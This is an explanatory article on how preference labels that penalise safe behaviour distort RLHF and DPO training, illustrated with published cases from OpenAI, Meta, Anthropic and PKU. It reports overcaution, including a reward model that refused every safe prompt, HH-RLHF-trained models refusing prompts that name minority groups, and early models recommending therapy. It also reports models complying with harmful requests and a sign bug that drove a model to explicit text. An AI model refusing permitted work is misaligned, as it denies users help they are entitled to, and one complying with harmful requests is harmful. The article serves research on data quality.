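# Unsafe labels in crowdsourced preference data: finding annotations that penalise safe behaviour

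## How preference labels train a model, and when a label is unsafe

Preference data are records of choices between answers. A person reads two answers a language model wrote to the same prompt and marks one as better. A developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together as a preference pair. Companies and research groups gather these pairs from paid annotators and volunteers on public websites. They use the pairs late in training, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make the model more useful, more pleasant to read and less likely to help people cause harm.

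Some preference labels penalise safe behaviour. For example, an annotator may mark down a correct refusal, or prefer an answer with dangerous instructions because it is more complete. The standard training method treats these labels like any others, so they push the model towards the worse answer. Whether the other labels outweigh them depends on how many there are of each, and on what the wrong labels have in common.

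### From a choice to a preference pair

The two answers usually come from a recent version of the model in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how annotators record their judgements of these answers. Many projects use a graded scale from 1 for "A is much better" to 5 for "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An eight-point version has no midpoint, so it doesn't allow ties. Other projects collect a separate score for each answer, and the developer pairs the best-scoring answer with one that scored lower. With either method, developers mostly keep the direction of the preference and discard its strength, so a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale are both recorded as B chosen and A rejected.

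Lambert points out that "chosen" means only that an answer is better than the other one on the screen, and that both answers may be correct or both wrong.

Paid annotators work from a labelling policy, a set of written rules for deciding which answer to prefer. The buyer of the data and the firm that supplies the annotators agree on this policy, which is often intricate and includes priorities and rulings on difficult cases. People who vote on a public comparison site or press the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer generally have no such policy and may apply any standard.

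### From preference pairs to a trained model

To train on pairs, a developer needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every answer a hidden score, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on how far apart the two scores are:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

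Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The margin is the first answer's score minus the second's, and it equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. If people prefer the first answer 90% of the time, the margin is $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. It is zero if they split evenly, negative if most prefer the second answer, and further from zero the more they agree.

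Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no fixed zero point that could stand for "safe enough".

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. The developer adjusts its weights to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

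Here $\phi$ denotes the reward model's weights, $r_\phi$ the score they produce, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of preference pairs, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the collection. If the model scores one answer 2.20 higher than the other, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum of losses when the label matches this ordering and 2.30 when it doesn't. The label only determines which answer is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$, so swapping them makes the same formula train the model in the opposite direction.

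In the next stage the developer trains the language model itself to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal, which is to raise the expected score minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the trained model and a fixed reference copy. For any score function $r$, this goal has a known best solution:

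$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the score. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model and no reward model:

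$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference copy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to that copy. The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ acts as an implicit score, so DPO in effect trains the language model itself as a reward model.

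Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair's contribution to the gradient is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$, where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so every implicit score is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight later rises above 0.5 if the model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, contrary to the label.

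Wrong labels therefore keep their influence as the model improves. Suppose 90% of the labels on one type of pair point the same way, and the model has reached a margin of 2.20. Each majority pair now has a weight of 0.1, and each minority pair a weight of 0.9. Nine majority pairs balance one minority pair, so the margin stops growing. If the minority labels are mistakes, each one now counts nine times as much as a correct label.

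### What makes a label unsafe

Neither loss has a term for whether the label is correct. Judging that requires a standard from outside the data, which here is the labelling policy. A label is unsafe if it favours the less safe answer where the policy requires the safer one.

Suppose a user asks how to read a former partner's messages without her noticing. Answer A is a refusal, meaning it declines the central request, while answer B names a spyware program and explains how to install it. If the policy tells annotators to prefer a refusal when a request involves covert surveillance, a vote for B is an unsafe label. If the user instead wants to recover messages from his own old phone and A declines again, the refusal is unnecessary because the policy allows the request, and a vote against it is correct. A count of votes against refusals can therefore include correct labels as well as unsafe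 ones.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, give probably the best reason for tying the definition to a document rather than to what is really safe. They distinguish prescriptive annotation, where a dataset's makers write down one view and annotators apply it, from descriptive annotation, where each annotator gives a personal view. "Error" has a clear meaning only under prescriptive annotation. Under descriptive annotation, a label that differs from the others may be a mistake or a sincere belief, and there is no agreed answer to settle which. Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because such data neither record the range of people's beliefs nor encode one belief consistently.

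Much preference data falls in that middle ground. Lambert lists as an open question whether even professional annotators who are given a policy follow it or their own values. A volunteer voting on a public site has no instructions to follow, so she breaks no rule by choosing the spyware answer. Her vote becomes an unsafe label when a developer uses it to train a model that is supposed to refuse. The standard is then the developer's own description of intended behaviour, such as the Model Spec that OpenAI shared in 2024. Two auditors using different documents can therefore correctly count different numbers of unsafe labels in the same data.

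### Four ways to arrive at the same label

The stored data doesn't show why an annotator voted for the spyware answer. She may have known the rule but slipped, either by clicking B when she meant to choose A or by losing track of which answer was which late in a long session. Software can cause the same error on a larger scale. If 1 means "A is better" and 8 means "B is better", a program that reads the scale backwards reverses every label in the batch. Swapping the pair's chosen and rejected answers, which is called flipping, fully corrects a slip.

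She may also have followed her instructions to the letter, and the instructions were bad. A policy can run to many pages while the screen shows one line that stands in for it, such as "prefer the answer that does what the user asked". For the spyware request, that line selects B. Under prescriptive annotation, according to Röttger and colleagues, disagreement between annotators is a warning: either people misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. A bad instruction can escape even this check, because annotators who all obey it will agree with one another. Flipping single labels doesn't get at the cause. Someone has to rewrite the line and relabel every pair to which annotators applied it. (If the full policy really does prefer the spyware answer, the label is not unsafe in the sense used here. It is faithful to a policy that needs changing.)

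Annotators gave other labels in answer to a different question from the one a later user of the data has in mind. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One response declines and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more complete and better organised. An annotator should choose the complete response when asked which is more helpful, and the refusal when asked which is less harmful. Because these two correct labels conflict, Dai and colleagues had annotators rank each pair twice, once per question. Labels can penalise safe behaviour when a project asks only the vague question "which is better?", or when somebody trains for safety on labels given for helpfulness.

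The chosen answer in a pair can still be unsafe. Dai and colleagues also had annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe on its own, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. When both answers to a prompt are unsafe, the harmlessness ranking still favours the less harmful one. That label is not unsafe, because it favours the safer answer, but it doesn't show that the chosen answer is safe. Bradley-Terry scores don't show this either, because they have no zero point. Dai and colleagues added one by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a score of zero. They then trained their harm-scoring model to place every real answer on the correct side of zero, as well as in the correct order.

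Finally, an annotator may have considered the policy carefully and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose a parent asks how to read a thirteen-year-old's messages in secret, and the policy requires annotators both to protect children and to respect privacy. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares such annotators to judges, who have to weigh principles that no statute has ranked. In its example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Annotators will pick different answers depending on whether they prioritise accuracy, referral to a doctor or calming the user, and each can defend the choice.

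Buyl and colleagues sort preference pairs by how the relevant principles apply to them. In a case of consensus, all the principles favour the same answer. In a case of conflict, at least two favour different answers, and in a case of indifference none is decisive. A label against a consensus is therefore an error under the policy, whatever the annotator's reasoning, while a label in a case of conflict or indifference is a judgement that the policy left open. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a similar distinction. He would treat disagreement in a consensus case as a misreading of the rules and any other disagreement as interpretation, which no list of rules can make unnecessary. He adds that the deciding judgement can come after annotation, from a tie-breaking rule or a method for combining several votes, and that auditors then cannot recover it from the final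 label.

The test is weak because someone must judge whether the principles agree, and Röttger and colleagues concede that even extensive guidelines leave gaps. Careless clean-up also does damage when an auditor flips a considered disagreement, because he replaces one person's reading of an open question with his own and records the result as a correction. Flipping a slip, by contrast, restores what the annotator meant. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs the instruction sheet, a comment from the annotator, or several people's ratings of the same pair, as well as the label.

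### Why direction matters more than the error rate

The percentage of wrong labels is, on its own, a nearly useless measure of how much harm unsafe labels do, and the losses above show why.

Take a group of $n$ pairs that all set a refusal against an answer that complies, and let $k$ of the labels favour the refusal. To keep things simple, let the reward model give the whole group one margin $m$, the score of refusing minus the score of complying. The group's total loss is

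$$-k \log \sigma(m) - (n-k) \log \sigma(-m)$$

and it is smallest where $\sigma(m) = k/n$, that is, where $m = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$. The learned margin is simply the log-odds of the votes.

Now add errors that are equally likely on every pair, or uniform noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe it as a flip of each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half. If $p$ is the share of clean labels that favour an answer, the share in the noisy data is

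$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With a 90% preference and 20% of labels flipped, the formula gives 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so the learned margin is less than half of what it should be, but its sign is still correct. The formula rearranges to $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$, which shows that noise of this kind moves every preference towards an even split by the same factor. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, it never changes which response is preferred.

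Uniform noise therefore reduces precision, and more data can restore some of it. When Chowdhury and colleagues correct the DPO loss for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, their bound on the remaining error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, the factor is 1.67, and about 2.8 times as many pairs would offset it.

Directional error, in which label errors are concentrated on one kind of content and point in the same direction, has a different effect. If 1,000 of 100,000 preference pairs contain a correct refusal, and annotators vote against 800 of those refusals but label every other pair correctly, the overall error rate is 0.8%, which most people would call excellent. But only 200 of the 1,000 refusal pairs favour refusing, so the learned log-odds for refusing are $\ln(200/800)$, or −1.39. The reward model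 therefore scores complying above refusing on the requests where the policy calls for a refusal.

Spread the same 800 errors evenly over all 100,000 pairs and about 8 of them land on refusals:

| Where the 800 wrong labels fall | Overall error rate | Refusals voted against | Learned log-odds for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all pairs | 0.8% | 8 of 1,000 | +4.82 |
| All on correct refusals | 0.8% | 800 of 1,000 | −1.39 |

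Reversing the preference for refusals takes 501 wrong labels if all of them fall on refusals. Uniform noise would need more than 50,000.

The effect of $m = -1.39$ on the language model depends on $\beta$. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the odds of refusing rather than complying are $e^{m/\beta}$ times the reference model's odds. This divides the odds by four when $\beta = 1$, and by $4^{10}$, or about a million, when $\beta = 0.1$. Training normally stops well short of this minimum, but it moves the odds in the same direction.

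The single margin is a simplification. A real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the 99,000 sound pairs may keep the refusal margin from falling, or the 800 bad ones may lower the scores of refusals to requests that the data never contained. The arithmetic alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

Some systematic errors are not directional in this sense. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers noise in which the error rate depends on whether the first or second listed answer is better, as when a rater habitually clicks the left-hand answer. If refusals appear on the left as often as on the right, this bias affects them no more than other answers, and the paper proves that such noise is equivalent to uniform noise for training purposes. The harmful errors are those that depend on content. *Reliability-Weighted Direct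 Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this distinction in its simulations, which set the share of flipped labels separately from how those labels are chosen, whether at random, according to features of the pair, or from among the clear-cut comparisons.

A correction designed for uniform noise doesn't fix the preference against refusing either. With the error rate set to its true value of 0.8%, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues moves the best margin for refusing from −1.39 to −1.42, slightly further in the wrong direction. This happens because the 200 correct votes are outnumbered within the refusal pairs, so the correction treats them as the noise.

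An average accuracy figure hides all of this because refusals make up 1% of the data. A random audit of 500 pairs would find about four wrong labels, few enough to look like occasional slips. Testing the reward model on held-out pairs is worse if the same annotators labelled them. Suppose two reward models rank everything else correctly, but the first always prefers the correct refusal and the second never does. The first agrees with 99.2% of the annotators' labels and the second with 99.8%, so a developer who selects by accuracy picks the second. Reporting refusals separately makes the gap visible, but the second model still scores higher, at 80% against 20%, until somebody checks those labels against the policy.

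## OpenAI and Meta: labels reversed by code or by instructions

Checking labels one by one against a policy assumes that the training code uses the labels in the right direction and that the annotators' instructions asked for the right thing. Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI reported problems with both. In most of these cases, the annotators had done what the company asked.

### The sign error of 2019

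In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book passages in a cheerful tone. Annotators read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even when its tone was positive. A reward model trained on these choices then scored the language model's continuations during reinforcement learning.

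Someone reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. As a result, during one run the language model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish. To see why it didn't here, take the quantity that training was supposed to maximise:

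$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

$r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\rho$ is the model it started as. The second term penalises $\pi$ for drifting away from $\rho$. This mattered a good deal in this experiment because the annotators judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Reversing the whole of $R$ gives $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$. Low-scoring text now earns the most, but so does text that the original model would hardly ever write, such as a string of unrelated words. The same bug, however, also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't print the faulty lines, but their account makes sense if the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left only the score with the wrong sign:

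| Score | Penalty | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Natural text with a high score |
| Correct | Reversed | High-scoring text that the original model would rarely write |
| Reversed | Reversed | Low-scoring text that the original model would rarely write |
| Reversed | Correct | Natural text with a low score, as in 2019 |

The best solution to the intended problem scales the original model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO, but the bug changes this factor to $e^{-r/\beta}$. The team had scaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an explicit passage scored three standard deviations below average, and $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, correct training would make it about 20 times less likely relative to an average passage, whereas the bug would make it about 20 times more likely.

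The more consistently annotators rejected explicit text, the lower its score fell and the more strongly the reversed reward pushed the model towards it, so good annotation made the outcome worse. For preference pairs, negating every score has the same effect as flipping every label, but an audit of the labels would have found nothing wrong.

### Testing the sign with known answers

Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, was already testing them with questions whose answers were known. A few trusted labellers answered a large set of questions, and the firm mixed the ones they agreed on into the ordinary work. It then removed freelancers who did badly on these questions. A similar test would have worked on the code.

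A developer could take 20 pairs with an obvious winner, such as a cheerful sentence and an explicit one, and compare the rewards for the two answers in each pair. If a working reward orders 90% of such pairs correctly, a reversed one orders 10% correctly. The chance that the working reward gets half or fewer of the 20 right is below one in 100,000 if its mistakes are independent.

The test has to use the number that the reinforcement learning algorithm receives. Testing the reward model alone would probably have missed the 2019 fault, which seems to have been in the code that used the model's scores. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\rho$, so the penalty is zero for every text and the test checks only the sign of the score. To check the penalty as well, the developer needs a model that has already drifted from $\rho$, and has to confirm that the drift lowers its reward.

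In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI used a test of this kind. For each request that called for a firm refusal, they generated four answers with a known correct order: a perfect refusal, two flawed ones (with judgemental language, for example) and an answer with the forbidden content. Before reinforcement learning, they checked whether the reward ranked these answers correctly. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data didn't separate the perfect refusal from the forbidden content at all. The test can distinguish this fault from a reversed sign.

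To stop bad runs sooner, Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labellers an equivalent of the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to halt production. They also recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model between batches, because their system for continuous labelling had been hard to debug.

### InstructGPT: helpfulness first in training

By 2022 OpenAI was training models on a much wider range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their ability to spot harmful output. For each prompt in the comparison data, a contractor ranked four to nine answers.

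OpenAI asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even if the user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A labeller could therefore follow the instructions at both stages and rank the same answers in opposite orders.

Ranking a refusal low was correct under the policy in force during training, but it is an unsafe label under the evaluation policy. One low rank also affects several preference pairs. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a refusal ranked last is the rejected answer in eight of them. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but measuring agreement couldn't have exposed a rule that they all followed.

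Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow the user's instructions even when doing so could cause real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The labelling rule is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because OpenAI left training with the opposite priority to future work and the models had also learned from written demonstrations of how to carry out instructions. In a smaller example of the same mechanism, OpenAI had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the team suspected that this was partly why the models hedged on simple questions.

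OpenAI justified its choice by arguing that whether a text does harm depends on its use. A developer might want toxic sentences to train a toxicity filter, for example, and the labellers couldn't see that context. OpenAI had earlier asked them to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this took too much guesswork. This is a fair reason to postpone a hard decision, but the labels still had to favour one kind of response in the meantime, and anyone who reuses them inherits that preference. A policy review could have found the conflict without any labels, by comparing the training instructions with the evaluation instructions.

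### Llama 2: excluding pairs that favour the unsafe answer

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a way to catch some unsafe labels during collection. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines. For safety, annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe behaviour, chose the safer of the model's two answers, and recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the resulting pairs, the chosen answer was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%.

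Meta excluded every pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe, saying it believed people would also prefer the safer response. The data can't confirm this belief, because the exclusion removes the pairs that would count against it. The three shares add up to 100% without these pairs, so they can't be used to tell whether or how often annotators preferred the unsafe answer.

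The rule makes sense as a filter for slips. An annotator told to pick the safest answer contradicts herself if she marks her choice unsafe and the alternative safe. Either the choice or one of the safety marks must be wrong, and the record alone doesn't show which. Flipping the pair would assume that the marks are right, while leaving it out loses one comparison but avoids that assumption.

However, the filter doesn't catch mistakes by an annotator who has misunderstood the policy. If she thinks instructions for installing spyware are harmless, she marks both answers safe and prefers the one with the instructions, and the filter keeps the pair. In 82% of the pairs Meta kept, both answers have the same safety label, so the filter can't use the labels to check the preference.

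### When the instructions leave something out

For GPT-4, OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the trained models were still brittle and sometimes behaved badly on prompts "where instructions to labelers were underspecified". OpenAI responded by adding a second reward during reinforcement learning. A GPT-4 classifier classified each answer using a written rubric, and the model was rewarded for refusing requests known to be harmful and answering requests known to be safe.

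Mu and colleagues give an example of how a gap in the instructions can affect labels. Some annotators who were ranking answers to users who had written about self-harm favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other regions. The annotators evidently meant well, and each choice looks safe on its own. But the instructions let them rely on a personal assumption, and when many annotators share an assumption, their errors go in the same direction. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such a gap often means relabelling old data or collecting new data.

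The same team met a more drastic case in which, by its own account, the individual labels weren't the problem. OpenAI had annotators who knew its safety policy well rate four answers to each prompt. Some prompts called for a refusal and others for a normal answer. The first model trained on these ratings refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. (It also got a perfect safety score.)

Mu and colleagues traced this to the instructions for collecting answers. The instructions called for four diverse answers to each prompt but didn't specify how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal that annotators could rate low. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data made up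 only 1% of the reward model's training set, and the other 99% didn't prevent the failure.

To repair the data, the team replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything, but in a human evaluation it still refused about 15% of safe prompts. A model trained with Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards refused 3%, but it was slightly less safe, with forbidden content in 2.7% of its answers compared with none for the model trained on the corrected data.

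Their method replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrow ones. A language model estimates whether an answer contains an apology, a refusal, judgemental language and so on. A simple formula turns these estimates into a reward, which the team adds to the ordinary reward model's score. Changing the rules therefore affects all the data at once without relabelling, but so does any mistake in them. The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest one judged 94% of these narrow questions correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

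A developer who writes the rules first has to decide what a good answer to each kind of prompt looks like and which bad answers the training data must include. With ordinary annotation, OpenAI looked for gaps by reviewing a sample of labels every week. It found the missing refusals only after training a model on the data.

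## HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF: when the preferred answer is not the safe one

OpenAI wrote its own labelling instructions and could reread them when a model misbehaved, but people who train on public preference data often look only at the pairs. In two popular public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, many pairs don't consist of a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This is mostly because annotators answered a different question from the one later users of the data had in mind, not because they made mistakes.

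### HH-RLHF: two tasks and no definition of harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF data. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn a worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

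The task had two versions. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), they tried to make the model use toxic language or assist with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, and then picked the *more harmful* reply. In the published red-teaming pairs, "chosen" marks the less harmful reply, which the worker did not pick.

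Anthropic had first asked red-teamers to choose the less harmful reply. Some found this confusing while they were trying to provoke a harmful one, which often led to errors in the data. Asking for the more harmful reply instead matched what the workers were doing, but it also steered each conversation towards worse behaviour, so after the first turn both replies often followed a dialogue that had already turned harmful.

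Bai and colleagues think this is why their models didn't learn what they call "hostage negotiation", where the assistant explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. The models could learn from the data what to avoid, but it contained few examples of a good reply. Some early models were also too cautious, recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

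Anthropic mostly left workers to decide what counted as helpful or harmful, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more closely. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic reviewed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because there was no labelling policy to check against, nobody can tell how much of the other 37% was error.

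Models could still learn something about safety from the labels. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on both parts of the data and tested it on a separate collection of chatbot dialogues. The model gave lower scores to the replies that the collection's annotators had marked as harmful.

A reward model trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF did much worse than chance on the other part. Flipping every helpfulness label would therefore have given better safety labels than using them unchanged. Training on a mixture of the two parts avoided this problem, probably because they contain different kinds of prompt, so the model could learn which standard applied to each kind.

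### A hand count of the red-teaming answers

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the chosen answers in the red-teaming part actually contain. They first read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories. They then sorted a random 10% of the part's 42,000 chosen conversations by hand, about 4,200 in all:

| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share |
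|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to engage, for example by repeating the question, asking for more information or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives what the red-teamer wanted, or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority group | 43.7% |

Random sampling adds an error of only about 1.5 percentage points to the last two figures. The larger uncertainty is that each conversation was judged by only one auditor.

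A label that prefers a harmful answer isn't necessarily unsafe, because the rejected answer may have been worse. Chehbouni and colleagues say this is why annotators preferred these answers, but they categorised only the chosen answers, so their audit can't confirm it. Given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the workers, some of the rejected answers were probably safer. The audit does show that "chosen" is a poor guide to both safety and quality, since nearly half of the chosen answers avoided harm only because the model had failed to respond properly.

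The prompts varied just as much, because each worker had their own idea of harm. Some workers asked about bestiality or violent crime. Others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forwards. When neither reply could hurt anyone, the question of which was more harmful had no sensible answer, so the label is probably close to random. The dataset doesn't record severity, so these pairs count as much in training as those about violent crime.

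### What models learned from the pairs

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older language models without extensive prior safety training. They used three versions of HH-RLHF: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers and then went through DPO.

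The team tested the models on XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that only look dangerous. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
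| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the red-teaming pairs made the models refuse more unsafe prompts, even though over 40% of the chosen answers in that part were harmful. Comparisons between two bad answers can therefore still improve a model's safety. But part of the increase comes from replies such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand", which were counted as refusals although they don't reflect a safety judgement. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full data, against 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute this to the many chosen answers in which the model had failed to understand the user.

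Refusals of safe prompts also depended heavily on which group the prompt mentioned. The team inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each of 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

Word counts suggest a cause. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming part, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness part. A model that uses a prompt's wording to determine which standard applies can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of danger. Removing the pairs with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every group, which fits this explanation. But it also reduced the training data, and all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts too, so weaker safety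 training may explain some of the drop.

This harm can arise even if every worker ranked the replies correctly, because the association would still come from the prompts they chose to write.

### PKU-SafeRLHF: rankings with a safety mark on each answer

PKU-SafeRLHF follows Dai and colleagues in ranking answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and giving each answer a safety mark. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report 44,600 prompts, 265,000 answers with safety marks and 166,800 preference records in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Some records hold both rankings, while others hold a single overall preference.

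Twenty-eight full-time annotators worked with an AI system to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They assigned unsafe answers to any of 19 harm categories and one of three severity levels. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and needs action by the authorities or professionals. Severe harm is widespread and lasting damage to groups of people.

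Many pairs contain two unsafe answers, which is unsurprising given how Ji and colleagues generated the data. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and the team instructed its main prompt-writing model to cover harms from minor to severe. The answers came from Llama models that the team had trained to follow instructions, rather than from Meta's chat versions, which also had safety training. The team chose these models because it wanted ones that had openly available training data and that other researchers could afford to train.

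The safety marks help to train the cost model, which is the harm-scoring model with a zero point that Dai and colleagues introduced. Let $y_h$ be the answer that the harmlessness ranking puts as more harmful and $y_\ell$ the less harmful one. For each answer, $s$ is $+1$ if annotators marked it unsafe and $-1$ if they marked it safe. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_\ell)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_\ell\,C(x,y_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

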